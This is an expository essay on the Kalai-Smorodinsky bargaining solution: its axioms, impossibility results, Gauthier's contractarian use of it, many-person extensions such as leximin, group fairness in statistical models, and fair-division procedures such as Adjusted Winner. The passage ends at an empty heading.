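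Alice and George's joint venture shows what can happen when a rule fails this condition. Suppose they begin with a pilot that can earn each of them up to 15 dollars more than disagreement would, and that the pilot continues if later talks fail. Both rules give (15, 15) for the pilot. The equal-gains rule then brings their total gains to (22.5, 22.5), the same as in a single negotiation. After the pilot, Alice can gain at most 10 dollars more and George 25, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each of them 6/11 of that maximum. Their total gains are then about 20.5 and 28.6 dollars, compared with 16.2 and 37.7 in a single negotiation. George would lose about 9 dollars by agreeing to the pilot first, so he has a good reason to refuse it.

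Rachmilevitch bases an axiom on this problem. Two players know their disagreement point but not yet whether the feasible set will be S or a larger set T. They would like an interim contract that leaves both better off if talks break down before they find out. The axiom, interim improvement, requires that there be such a contract that leaves the final agreement unchanged whether the set turns out to be S or T. Only the proportional solutions satisfy this axiom together with individual rationality, translation invariance and a continuity condition. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies the other three conditions but not interim improvement.

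Two triangles show why. Let S have corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let T have corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). When the outer edge is straight, the solution is the midpoint of the part of that edge that both players still accept. An interim contract leaves this midpoint unchanged in S only if it gives both players the same amount, and in T only if it gives player 1 twice as much as player 2. No contract that gives both players something meets both conditions. The Nash solution picks the same midpoints, so it fails too.

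The players could instead sign a pair of contracts, one for S and one for T. Rachmilevitch answers that such contracts may be complicated and costly, and give no protection before the uncertainty ends. A harder criticism, which he accepts as legitimate, is that the axiom also applies to pairs of problems from unrelated negotiations. Kalai's condition about stages also applies to such pairs.

### Why no rule can have everything

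The equal-gains solution satisfies strong monotonicity but not scale invariance, and the reverse is true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. No solution satisfies both conditions together with weak Pareto optimality and symmetry.

To prove this, take any rectangle with corners (0, 0), (a, 0), (0, b) and (a, b), and put disagreement at (0, 0). Dividing person 1's utility by a and person 2's by b turns it into the unit square. Symmetry requires equal utilities there, and the only weakly Pareto optimal point with equal utilities is (1, 1). The solution for the original rectangle is its outer corner, (a, b), by scale invariance.

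The triangle of points with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 contains the rectangle with outer corner (0.5, 1.5), so by strong monotonicity person 2 must get at least 1.5 from the triangle. It also contains the rectangle with outer corner (1.5, 0.5), so person 1 must get at least 1.5. These amounts add up to at least 3, but the triangle allows a total of at most 2.

The proof needs all four conditions. Without weak Pareto optimality, a rule could always leave the parties at d. Without symmetry, a dictatorial rule that gives person 1 the most they can get and leaves person 2 at the disagreement utility would meet the remaining conditions.

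The conflict depends on how little information a bargaining problem contains. Kıbrıs and Tapkı, in *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement*, study a richer model in which the payoffs from breakdown depend on who walked out. In that model, a class of rules satisfies strong monotonicity, scale invariance, weak Pareto optimality and continuity. This is probably because the difference between two breakdown payoffs can serve as a unit for a person's utility, and this unit does not change when the feasible set grows. In Nash's model, a scale-invariant rule has to get its unit from the feasible set.

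### Concessions and Gauthier's theory of justice

One minus a person's relative gain is

(aᵢ − xᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ),

the share of their largest possible gain that they give up. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the larger of the two shares as small as possible, and at that point the shares are equal. Alice and George each concede 6/13, or about 46 per cent. This is the same rule, but it now describes people who start from what they hope for and come down, whereas the relative gain starts at breakdown and goes up.

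Driesen's *Proportional concessions and the leximin solution* (2012) turns the idea into an axiom, which requires that no player benefit when all players together make concessions in proportion to their ideal utilities. Driesen uses the axiom to characterise the leximin solution, which maximises the smallest relative gain, then the second smallest, and so on. With two players, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

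The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of justice on the concession form. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tries to derive morality from a bargain among rational people who each pursue their own ends. They see that they would do better by cooperating, but they have to agree on how to share the gains. Each person first claims the most they could get. These claims are incompatible, so they settle on the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Gauthier called this principle minimax relative concession. His zero point can differ from the outcome of failed talks, because he excludes what people gained by making others worse off.

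A relative concession is a pure number, so bargainers can compare their concessions without a common unit of utility. This was useful to Gauthier, who wanted to derive morality from the bargain rather than assume it. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, holds that the whole theory depends on whether the principle is workable and compelling. Fishkin (2009), in *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification*, denies that the principle defines "essential justice", as Gauthier had claimed.

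Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, collects the objections to Gauthier's principle. Jean Hampton argued that Gauthier was appealing to intuitions about fairness under the language of contracts, and that people with other intuitions would prefer another rule. Gauthier replied that he defended his principle through an analysis of rational bargaining. But that analysis assumes that everyone has equal bargaining power, which Uzan-Milofsky considers unrealistic, since real bargains depend on skill, circumstances and how badly each side needs a deal. Gilbert Harman suspected that equal concessions are only the most salient solution, meaning the one people notice most readily. Salience depends on psychology, and different people may find different solutions salient. Hampton also pointed out that in larger groups a person's bargaining position depends on what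 they could get by joining a different coalition.

According to Uzan-Milofsky, only the attacks of orthodox game theorists such as Ken Binmore made Gauthier give way. Game theorists had modeled bargaining as a sequence of offers. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a good until one of them accepts. Kıbrıs recounts a later result that, as the two become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. This result is awkward for Gauthier's claim that rational bargaining leads to equal relative concessions. Hervé Moulin did construct a game in 1984 that produces the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but he designed its rules for that purpose.

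Gauthier stopped defending the 1986 version of his theory in 1993. In a 2013 article he rejected orthodox rational choice theory but kept the principle, under the name "maximin proportionate gain". Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, agrees with him that the orthodox theory cannot justify it. According to Hurley's review of *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier's 2022 collection, the new theory holds that rational people aim at Pareto optimal outcomes instead of choosing the best reply to what others do, and the principle specifies which of these outcomes are fair. Gauthier thus concedes much of Hampton's point, because the principle is now a standard of fairness and has to be defended as one.

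### Is a scale from 0 to 1 a comparison?

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't require knowing whether 70 dollars mean more to George than 30 dollars mean to Alice. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two views of the numbers in a bargaining problem. On the view behind the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the numbers have no meaning beyond representing each person's choices between gambles, while on the view behind the equal-gains and utilitarian solutions, they have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay.

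The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a slightly awkward fit for the first view, because it sets one person's number equal to another's. If the numbers can't be meaningfully compared between people, it is unclear why it should matter that they are equal.

A critic can go further and say that the solution covertly compares people. In any single problem it gives the same answer as the proportional solution with p = a − d, so in the joint venture it matches 70 dollars of gain for George with 30 for Alice. Calling this equal treatment seems to assume that getting everything matters as much to one person as to the other, and often it does not. Suppose two patients have to share a dose of painkiller. One is in agony, the other has a mild headache, and each patient's utility rises in proportion to the amount received. Each patient's fraction of the possible gain is 0 with none of the dose and 1 with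 all of it, so the solution gives each of them half.

But if this is a hidden comparison of well-being, it is an odd one, because a measure of how much things matter to people should not change when somebody thinks of a new plan. When a new plan raised George's largest gain to 100 dollars, the solution began to match 100 of his dollars with 30 of Alice's, although neither of them cared any more or less about money than before. In the example of the growing square, the rate went from 1:1 to 2:1, which is why player 2 lost.

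The scale makes more sense as a convention about claims, in which each person has an equal claim to the best the situation could offer them, and the relative gain measures how far the agreement meets that claim. Chapman (2012), in *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, takes this approach to values that have no common measure, and proposes to satisfy them in equal proportion. He begins by contrasting five people who each suffer a certain pain with one person whose pain is five times as great. He regards helping the five, which reduces the incidence of suffering, as different from helping the one, which reduces suffering itself.

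Yves Sprumont's 2013 paper *On relative egalitarianism* supports the convention with axioms, two of which go beyond fairly standard conditions. One strengthens the idea that a lottery between two alternatives is at least as good as the worse of them. The other requires that society's ranking of the old alternatives stay the same when new ones are added that nobody finds better than their present best or worse than their present worst. This second axiom makes the ends of each person's range important without any claim that the ranges are equally long.

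Even so, the convention includes a moral judgement about people, and the uniqueness proof for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shows where it enters. Scale invariance lets us redraw any problem so that both people's gains run from 0 to 1. Symmetry then requires equal treatment whenever swapping the two people leaves the redrawn set unchanged. An arbitrator who accepts both conditions has to decide as if the two people had equally much at stake, even without believing that they do. This is sensible for a grid operator who cannot tell what a kilowatt is worth to each household, but it is a bad policy for the two patients, because a doctor can see which of them is in agony.

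## What changes with three or more people?

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is defined the same way for any number of people, as the last feasible point on the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. With n people, each is guaranteed 1/n of their largest possible gain rather than half, because they can draw lots instead of tossing a coin. But with three or more people, the solution can waste things that somebody wants.

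Suppose three people have to divide one unit of good a and one unit of good b, and they get nothing if they disagree. Person 1 wants only a, and persons 2 and 3 want only b. If each person's utility equals the amount they receive of the good they want, the feasible utilities satisfy x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1), so the solution has the form (t, t, t), and the limit on b gives t = ½. Half of good a goes unused, although person 1 wants it.

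This cannot happen with two people, because mixing in a small chance of the other person's best agreement turns one person's spare utility into a gain for both. Here, a chance of person 2's best agreement takes some of b from person 3, and a chance of person 3's best agreement takes some from person 2, so person 1's spare utility is no use to either of them.

Giving person 1 the rest of a would remove the waste and yield (1, ½, ½), but any rule that always removes such waste has to give up some other property.

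### Roth's impossibility theorem

Roth published a proof in 1979 that no solution for three or more people satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity. The proof compares two problems, both with the disagreement point (0, 0, 0).

Let S be the line segment from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1), together with everything that free disposal adds below it. This is the two-good problem with persons 1 and 3 exchanged, so person 3 is now the only one who wants a. Let T be the set in which each utility is between 0 and 1 and the three add up to at most 2. We can think of T as the problem of dividing the same two goods when everyone finds them interchangeable and nobody can use more than one unit in total. T contains S, and both sets have the ideal point (1, 1, 1).

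In S, Pareto optimality gives person 3 all of good a, and so a utility of 1. In T, symmetry and Pareto optimality give everyone 2/3. But restricted monotonicity requires that nobody get less from T than from S, so person 3 would have to get 1 from T. So the three conditions cannot all hold. For n people, the same argument works if the utilities in T add up to at most n − 1, so that everyone gets (n − 1)/n.

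The proof does not use scale invariance, so giving it up would not help. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution goes from (½, ½, ½) in S to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) in T, so everyone gains. It satisfies restricted monotonicity here only because it withholds half of good a from person 3 in S.

Roth's own version of S had no free disposal and was only the triangle with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Person 3's utility in this triangle is always the sum of the other two people's utilities, so the only point with equal utilities is (0, 0, 0), and equal fractions leave everyone with nothing. With free disposal, the solution is at least weakly Pareto optimal.

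### What to give up

One response is to accept weak Pareto optimality and keep the other axioms, as the proposal for sharing cuts in solar output does. A grid operator might then limit a household's output even though the extra output would have harmed nobody, which would be hard to explain to the household.

Imai kept full Pareto optimality and weakened monotonicity. His solution applies leximin to relative gains. All the relative gains rise together until some people can go no higher without pushing somebody else below the common level. Those people's gains are then held fixed while the others' keep rising. In the two-good problem, persons 2 and 3 stop at ½ and person 1 goes on to 1.

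Leximin always gives a single answer because the feasible set is convex. For example, relative gains of (½, 1) and (1, ½) would tie, but their midpoint, (¾, ¾), is also feasible and beats both. In *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) construct a game of proposals and votes in which self-interested players reach the leximin outcome, even if the designer does not know their preferences. They assume that each person's favourite outcome leaves everyone else with nothing. The two-good problem does not meet this assumption, since person 1 can have all of a while the others share b.

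Imai proved that leximin is the only solution that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, restricted independence and a weaker form of individual monotonicity. Restricted independence is Nash's independence axiom limited to cases where the ideal point does not move. The weaker monotonicity axiom says that person i must not lose if the feasible set grows but the combinations of utilities that the others can have stay the same. Driesen (2016) states it precisely in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*.

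With two people, deleting one person's utility leaves only the range of the other's, so the axiom is the same as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. With three people, it applies less often. In Roth's example, persons 1 and 2 must share one unit in S, but in T they can have one unit each, at (1, 1, 0). Because the possible combinations of their utilities have changed, the axiom doesn't rule out a loss for person 3, and leximin lowers person 3's utility from 1 to 2/3. Imai also needs restricted independence as a separate axiom, which brings back part of the axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky had replaced.

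A tiny change in the problem can also change the leximin outcome sharply. Suppose that delivering all of good a to person 1 uses up 1 per cent of good b, so that the limit on b becomes x₂ + x₃ + 0.01x₁ ≤ 1. Person 1 can now gain only if someone else loses, so leximin gives each person 1/2.01, or about 0.498. Person 1's share of a falls from all of it to less than half, although letting person 1 keep all of a would reduce each of the others' shares by only 0.0025. The outcome is Pareto optimal, but it closely resembles the waste that leximin was supposed to remove. The Nash solution still gives person 1 all of a.

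Driesen also drops symmetry. Models of bargaining as a series of moves often produce unequal outcomes when the procedure treats people differently, so a rule meant to describe real negotiations should perhaps allow for this. Each solution in Driesen's family assigns every person a fixed weight and applies leximin to their relative gains divided by these weights. If person 2 has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, the solution to the two-good problem is (1, 2/3, 1/3).

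The axiom that leads to this family concerns people who leave early. Suppose three people can each have a relative gain of up to 1, subject to two limits:

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.2 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.

Leximin with equal weights gives (0.7, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose person 3 then takes 0.5 and leaves, and the other two renegotiate over what remains. Person 1 can still get 1, but person 2 can get at most 0.5, so equal fractions would now give them 0.8 and 0.4. An older axiom, bilateral consistency, requires them to stay at 0.7 and 0.5. The Nash solution satisfies this axiom, but rules based on the ideal point generally do not. Driesen argues that the second negotiation is a poor guide to the first, because person 2's best outcome has halved and person 1's hasn't changed. He therefore requires the old agreement to stand only if both people's best outcomes have changed in the same proportion. This will seem reasonable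 only to someone who already believes that best outcomes matter in bargaining.

### When a newcomer arrives

In 1983, William Thomson gave a reason for preferring the original solution despite its waste. In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, he considered a group that has already divided something when another person arrives with an equally good claim. Making room for the newcomer will usually leave somebody worse off. Population monotonicity requires that none of the people already present gain from the arrival. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) describes this as solidarity, meaning that if accommodating the newcomer requires sacrifices, everyone should share in them.

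The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets this requirement. A newcomer does not change the best outcome available to each original member, because in that outcome the newcomer receives nothing. If the larger group can give everyone a fraction t of their largest possible gain, the original group could give its members the same fraction without the newcomer. The common fraction therefore cannot rise when somebody joins.

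Thomson proved that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies population monotonicity, scale invariance, continuity, anonymity and Pareto optimality. Pareto optimality has to be the weak form here. Anonymity means that the agreement doesn't depend on who is called person 1, and continuity means that small changes in the feasible set cause only small changes in the agreement.

For a group of two, the uniqueness proof is short. We rescale the problem S so that the ideal point is (1, 1) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky point is (x, x), with x at least ½. We then add a third person and build a three-person problem T. In T, persons 1 and 2 face S if person 3 gets nothing, persons 2 and 3 face a copy of S if person 1 gets nothing, and persons 3 and 1 face a copy of S if person 2 gets nothing. T also includes the point (x, x, x), all mixtures of these agreements, and whatever free disposal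 requires.

No agreement in S gives a total of more than 1 + x, since at least one person gets no more than x. Because x is at least ½, 1 + x is at most 3x. No point of T therefore has a total above 3x, so (x, x, x) is the highest point of T with equal utilities. T stays the same when person 1 takes person 2's place, 2 takes 3's and 3 takes 1's, so anonymity requires equal utilities, and weak Pareto optimality makes the solution (x, x, x). Persons 1 and 2 must not gain when person 3 joins them, so each must have received at least x in S, and only (x, x) gives them both that much.

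The example with the two limits shows how demanding the axiom is. Suppose that persons 1 and 2 are there first and person 3 arrives later:

| Solution | Relative gains before | Relative gains after |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.84, 0.36, 0.64 |
| Leximin | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

Under the Nash solution and leximin, person 2 gets less when person 3 arrives, which frees something that only person 1 can use. Person 1 therefore gains from the arrival, which population monotonicity rules out. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies the axiom by leaving 0.2 of person 1's possible gain unused, but this does not help persons 2 and 3. It is fair to object to person 1 gaining while person 2 loses, but it is much less clear that the remedy should be to forgo person 1's gain.

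### What groups can claim

The ideal point lists what each person could get alone and contains nothing about what two or more people could get together. Babaioff and Feige (2019), in *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*, show why this matters when people can pay each other. Four people each receive one of four items, and they value them, in money, as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
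|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 |

If they disagree, they choose items in random order, which is worth 6, 8, 6 and 12 to them on average. The best assignment gives persons 2 and 4 the items they value most and is worth 40 in total, 8 more than the random order. Babaioff and Feige take each person's ideal to be the value of their favourite item, without payments: 8, 12, 8 and 20. The largest possible gains are 2, 4, 2 and 8, which add up to 16. Only 8 is available, so each person gets half of their largest gain, and they end with 7, 10, 7 and 16.

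Persons 1 and 2 now have 17 between them, although no assignment of the items is worth more than 16 to them. The extra unit comes from persons 3 and 4, who want entirely different items. The usual definition takes each person's ideal after payments, which makes this worse. Each person's largest possible gain is then the whole 8, so each gains 2, and persons 1 and 2 end with 18 between them.

If each pair had negotiated separately, persons 1 and 2 would have got about 6.7 and 9.3, and persons 3 and 4 would have got 7.2 and 16.8. The first pair would therefore prefer one joint negotiation and the second pair two separate ones, and the solution gives no way to choose between them. Babaioff and Feige propose a different rule, which equalises gains over disagreement as far as possible without giving any group more than its best assignment is worth to it. The Nash solution also breaks this limit,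 and can even give one person more than their favourite alternative is worth to them.

Leximin does not help in this example, because money can move between all four people and equal fractions already waste nothing. It helps when no money connects unrelated negotiations. In the two-good problem, person 1 has no dealings with persons 2 and 3, but equal fractions limit person 1 to ½ because the other two are competing. Leximin gives each part of the problem the result it would have had alone.

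### Many bargainers with one goal

A different objection concerns people who want the same thing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies whether agents in distant parts of a very large universe could cooperate without contact. The idea is that agents who reason alike will probably decide alike, so an agent who takes the others' values into account has evidence that they are doing the same. Since these agents cannot talk, they must arrive at the same compromise independently. A suitable rule would be a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out.

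Treutlein thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution suits this purpose less well than Nash's. Suppose players 1 and 2 have the same utility function and player 3 has another. Disagreement gives (2, 2, 1), and cooperation produces one extra unit of utility, which can be split in any proportion between the shared goal and player 3's goal. Each player can gain at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits the unit equally between the two goals and gives (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). With three different goals, each would receive a third, so Treutlein thinks the goal that two players share should receive two thirds. The Nash solution gives it that much, because the product of gains is s²(1 − s) when the shared goal receives s, and this is largest at s = 2/3.

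If a million players favored the first goal and one favored the second, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would still split the unit equally between the two goals, because it depends only on the smallest relative gain and not on how many people have it. This is a serious problem if the bargainers are the people whose interests count. It matters less if each bargainer represents a separate cause, although someone then has to decide which causes are separate.

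Treutlein also rejects the idea that better prospects should earn a player more. On this view, fairness means splitting the gains equally or according to power, and an equal split makes sense only if the players have a common currency. A more useful test is whether some players could do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves, as they might if another player gains a lot and contributes little. Nash's solution sometimes fails this test, and Treutlein finds that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does no better.

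The remaining reasons concern which rule distant agents would be likely to find. The axioms for the many-person Kalai-Smorodinsky solution seem more contrived to Treutlein than those for Nash's solution, and fewer models of offers and counter-offers lead to it. Searches on Google Scholar found more than ten times as many papers for Nash's solution, though Treutlein admits this may be because it came first and Nash is famous. These reasons matter little to an arbitrator, who can announce the rule.

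### Groups in a data set as bargainers

Ignoring how many people are in each group is sometimes intentional. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, consider a single statistical model that makes predictions about several groups of people, where improving the predictions for one group can worsen them for another. They treat each group as one bargainer so that a small group does not lose out just because it is small.

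A group's zero is its average error under a baseline that ignores everything known about the individuals, such as predicting the overall mean income for everyone. Its ideal is the lowest average error that any model of the permitted kind could achieve for that group alone. If R(f) is the group's average error under model f, f₀ is the baseline and f* is the group's best model, its relative improvement is

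(R(f₀) − R(f)) / (R(f₀) − R(f*)).

Han and colleagues choose the model that makes the smallest relative improvement among the groups as large as possible. No group is worse off than under the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the permitted models, because choosing it would give every group a relative improvement of 0.

They prove that this criterion is the only one that satisfies Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms when there are two groups, and that its leximin version is the only one that satisfies Imai's when there are more. The waste also disappears if the error measure is strictly convex, a common condition which means that the average of two different models always has a lower error than the average of their errors. If model f is better than model g for one group and no worse for the others, the average of f and g is better than g for every group, so g cannot be the best choice.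 For the same reason, only one model maximises the smallest relative improvement, and it is also the leximin choice.

They go too far in writing that individual monotonicity guarantees that a richer class of models benefits every group. If the richer class improves one group's best result, the other group can lose, as Alice did when George's prospects improved.

The tests use the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of full-time workers in each of the 50 states from one characteristic at a time: age, education, marital status or whether the person was the head of the household. They divided the workers by sex or by race, which made 400 cases with two groups each. In 26 per cent of the cases, one group's largest possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

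The most striking case is predicting income from age in North Dakota, where non-white workers have about ten times as much to gain as white workers. An existing method called minimax regret minimises the largest shortfall from a group's own best result, without dividing by what the group could gain. It gives non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement but leaves white workers worse off than under the baseline, at −74 per cent. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gives each group 57 per cent of its possible improvement.

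The method is designed to equalize percentages, so this result does not show that it is fairer. If white workers' largest possible improvement is 1 unit of error, non-white workers' is about 10. Moving from minimax regret to equal fractions then reduces the error for white workers by about 1.3 units and raises it for non-white workers by about 2.5. These changes can be compared directly, unlike utilities in Nash's bargaining problem, because error in predicted income is the same quantity for both groups. Someone who thinks a unit of error harms everyone equally could reasonably prefer minimax regret, or a method that at least keeps both groups above the baseline. Han and colleagues accept that the choice depends on which axioms fit the situation, and that a different baseline changes the answer. All 400 of their cases have only two groups, and they leave open how to compute the leximin version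 efficiently for more.

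## How does the solution become a rule for dividing resources?

So far we have mostly taken the feasible set as given, but when people divide an inheritance or marital property, we can calculate it from the items and how much each person values them.

### The division problem

Suppose n people have equal claims to m items, one unit of each. Let zᵢₖ be the fraction of item k that person i receives. An allocation is feasible if no fraction is negative and the fractions of each item add up to 1. Person i values the whole of item k at uᵢₖ, and the value of a share is the sum

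uᵢ(zᵢ) = uᵢ₁zᵢ₁ + uᵢ₂zᵢ₂ + … + uᵢₘzᵢₘ.

Economists call such utilities additive. Half a car counts for half as much as a car, and the car's value does not depend on who gets the boat. This is often false, since a boat is worth less to someone with no car to tow it. Economists still assume it because the alternatives are impractical. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* that describing how objects complement each other is hard with six objects and impossible with ten or more. Six objects form 63 bundles, and ten form 1,023. Websites that calculate fair divisions therefore ask each visitor to spread a fixed number of points over the items, 1,000 on Spliddit and 100 on Adjusted Winner, and treat the points as values. People can share a pet or a grandfather clock by taking turns or drawing lots, though Bogomolnaia and Moulin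 (2016) note in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* that people usually want as few such arrangements as possible.

Each feasible allocation gives a list of n utilities, and these lists make up the feasible set S. This set is convex even without lotteries, because the average of two allocations is also an allocation, and with additive utilities it gives each person the average of their utilities from the two. Free disposal means people may leave part of an item unused.

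To apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution we still need a disagreement point and an ideal point. The usual choice is that disagreement leaves everyone with nothing, and that each person's ideal is to receive everything. Person i's relative gain is then

uᵢ(share) / uᵢ(whole).

If everyone has 100 points to distribute, a relative gain of 0.6 means that a person's share contains 60 of their own points. In an earlier draft, *Competitive Fair Division under linear preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) call the rule that equalises relative gains "relative egalitarian" and identify it as an instance of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Their later papers shorten the name to the egalitarian rule. Many papers also call the equal-gains solution egalitarian, so the name "egalitarian division rule" is less likely to cause confusion.

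### Finding the division

For any number of people, we can find the highest common fraction t by solving a linear program:

maximise t, subject to

uᵢ₁zᵢ₁ + … + uᵢₘzᵢₘ ≥ t(uᵢ₁ + … + uᵢₘ) for every person i,

z₁ₖ + … + zₙₖ ≤ 1 for every item k,

zᵢₖ ≥ 0 for every person and item.

Each person must get at least a fraction t of what the whole bundle is worth to them, and the shares of each item can't add up to more than the whole item. The unknowns are t and the nm shares, and the constraints never multiply two unknowns together, so standard software solves even large cases quickly. The largest possible t is at least 1/n, because splitting every item equally gives each person 1/n of the bundle's value to them.

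If everyone puts at least one point on every item, the program gives everyone a utility of exactly t. If somebody were above t, that person could give a small amount of something to each of the others, who would all value it. Everyone would then be above t, which contradicts the assumption that t was the maximum. A similar argument shows that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

When some people put zero points on some items, the program can leave items unused even though somebody wants them, as in the earlier example where one person wants only good a and two others want only good b. We then use leximin, rerunning the program for those who can still gain until nobody can.

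The sharp jumps of leximin also occur in the points form. In the two-good example, if the two people who want b each move one of their 100 points to a, the first person's share of a falls from all of it to about half. The rule for goods varies continuously with people's values only when all the values are positive, although Bogomolnaia and colleagues describe it as continuous.

### Adjusted Winner

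Two people can find the egalitarian division with pencil and paper, using a procedure called Adjusted Winner that Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised. Suppose that A and B are divorcing and distribute their points like this:

| | House | Car | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Each item first goes to the person who put more points on it. A gets the house and the car, worth 80 of A's points, and B gets the boat, worth 40 of B's. A is ahead and now has to hand things over until the totals are equal. A starts with the item for which the ratio of A's points to B's is lowest. The ratio is 50/40 = 1.25 for the house and 30/20 = 1.5 for the car, so the house goes first. If A hands over a fraction x of it, the totals are equal when

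80 − 50x = 40 + 40x

x = 4/9.

A keeps the car and 5/9 of the house, and B has the boat and 4/9 of the house. By their own valuations, each has 520/9 points, or about 57.8.

The order matters because A wants to give up as little as possible for each point that B gains. If A handed over part of the car instead, A would have to give up 80 per cent of it to make the totals equal, and both would end with only 56 points.

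We can also check that no other division gives both people more. Suppose we count each of A's points four times and each of B's five times. The house then adds 200 to the total whoever gets it. The car adds 120 if A gets it and 100 if B does, and the boat adds 80 if A gets it and 200 if B does. The largest possible total is therefore 200 + 120 + 200 = 520. If both people had more than 520/9 points, the total would be more than 9 × 520/9 = 520, which is impossible. Weights like these exist for any number of people, by the theory of linear programming. At the solution, each item goes only to people whose weighted value for it is highest.

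Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that always reaches a Pareto optimal division, gives both people the same number of points and splits at most one item. They also show that it is equivalent to maximizing the smaller of the two totals while splitting at most one item. Adjusted Winner is therefore the two-person case of the linear program, with the added condition that at most one item is split.

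With n people, at most n − 1 items need to be split. For example, two people might share both a house and a car. If they would trade shares of the house for shares of the car at different rates, both can gain by swapping, so the division was not Pareto optimal. If their rates are the same, they can swap without loss until one of them owns all of the house or all of the car. With more people, the same argument applies to swaps that go around in a circle.

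Aziz and colleagues list proposed uses of Adjusted Winner in divorces, border conflicts, water disputes and arguments over the format of debates. New York University patented the procedure and licensed it to a law firm. According to one analysis they cite, the agreement that Israel and Egypt reached during Jimmy Carter's presidency is very close to what Adjusted Winner would have produced. That is encouraging, but neither government assigned points itself, so the comparison depends on points that someone else assigned afterwards.

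### Is "nothing" the right zero?

If a divorcing couple fail to agree, a court will divide their property, so they do not lose everything. If A and B expected the court to split every item equally, their disagreement point in Nash's sense would be (50, 50). Neither would accept less than 50, so A could get at most 67.5 points and B at most 64. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would then give A 58.75 points and B 57, instead of 57.8 each.

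The difference is small here, but it shows that the egalitarian division rule does not predict how A and B would bargain. Its zero and ideal point reflect the idea that each person starts with nothing and has an equal claim to everything, so the rule suits siblings with equal rights to an estate better than a couple where one spouse has a strong case in court.

### The same fraction of everything

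Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler reached the rule in a different way in 1978. They called a division egalitarian equivalent if there is one reference bundle that everyone finds exactly as good as their own share. It need not be possible to give everyone this bundle at once. In the usual version, the bundle contains the same fraction t of every item. A finds the car and 5/9 of the house exactly as good as 57.8 per cent of each of the house, the car and the boat, and B finds the boat and 4/9 of the house exactly as good as that same bundle.

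With additive utilities, a fraction t of everything is worth t times as much as everything. If person i is indifferent between their share and that fraction, then uᵢ(share) = t × uᵢ(whole), so t is person i's relative gain. The efficient division in which everyone is indifferent to the same fraction of the whole is therefore the one with equal relative gains. The argument works for any utility function that grows in proportion to the bundle, so that u(λy) = λu(y). Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, use this larger class, which also includes people who need items in fixed proportions, such as processors and memory. ("Manna" is the field's word for whatever there is to divide.)

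For other utility functions, equal relative gains and egalitarian equivalence can give different divisions. Suppose A and B divide a cake, and that A's utility is the share x while B's is the square root of B's share. Both want more cake, so egalitarian equivalence gives each half. Equal relative gains give A about 62 per cent and B about 38, as in the tariff example, because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on B's caution about gambles, while egalitarian equivalence depends only on which riskless shares B finds equally good.

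On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, a relative gain of 0.6 is as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome, but on a points form it is as good as 60 per cent of everything. The two scales give different numbers for the same share if an heir would rather have 60 per cent of an estate for certain than a 60 per cent chance of all of it, as I suspect most heirs would. So the egalitarian division rule is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution only if we treat the points as the utilities. For an arbitrator this is probably an improvement, because an heir no longer gets less for disliking risk.

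Egalitarian equivalence also does not specify which reference bundle to use. If we measured A's and B's shares in houses instead of in fractions of the whole bundle, A would keep 70 per cent of the house. A would have 65 points and B 52, and each would value their share as much as 1.3 houses. The whole bundle is a more natural reference because it does not favour whoever puts more points on the house, but choosing it is a further judgement about fairness.

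### What utilities leave out

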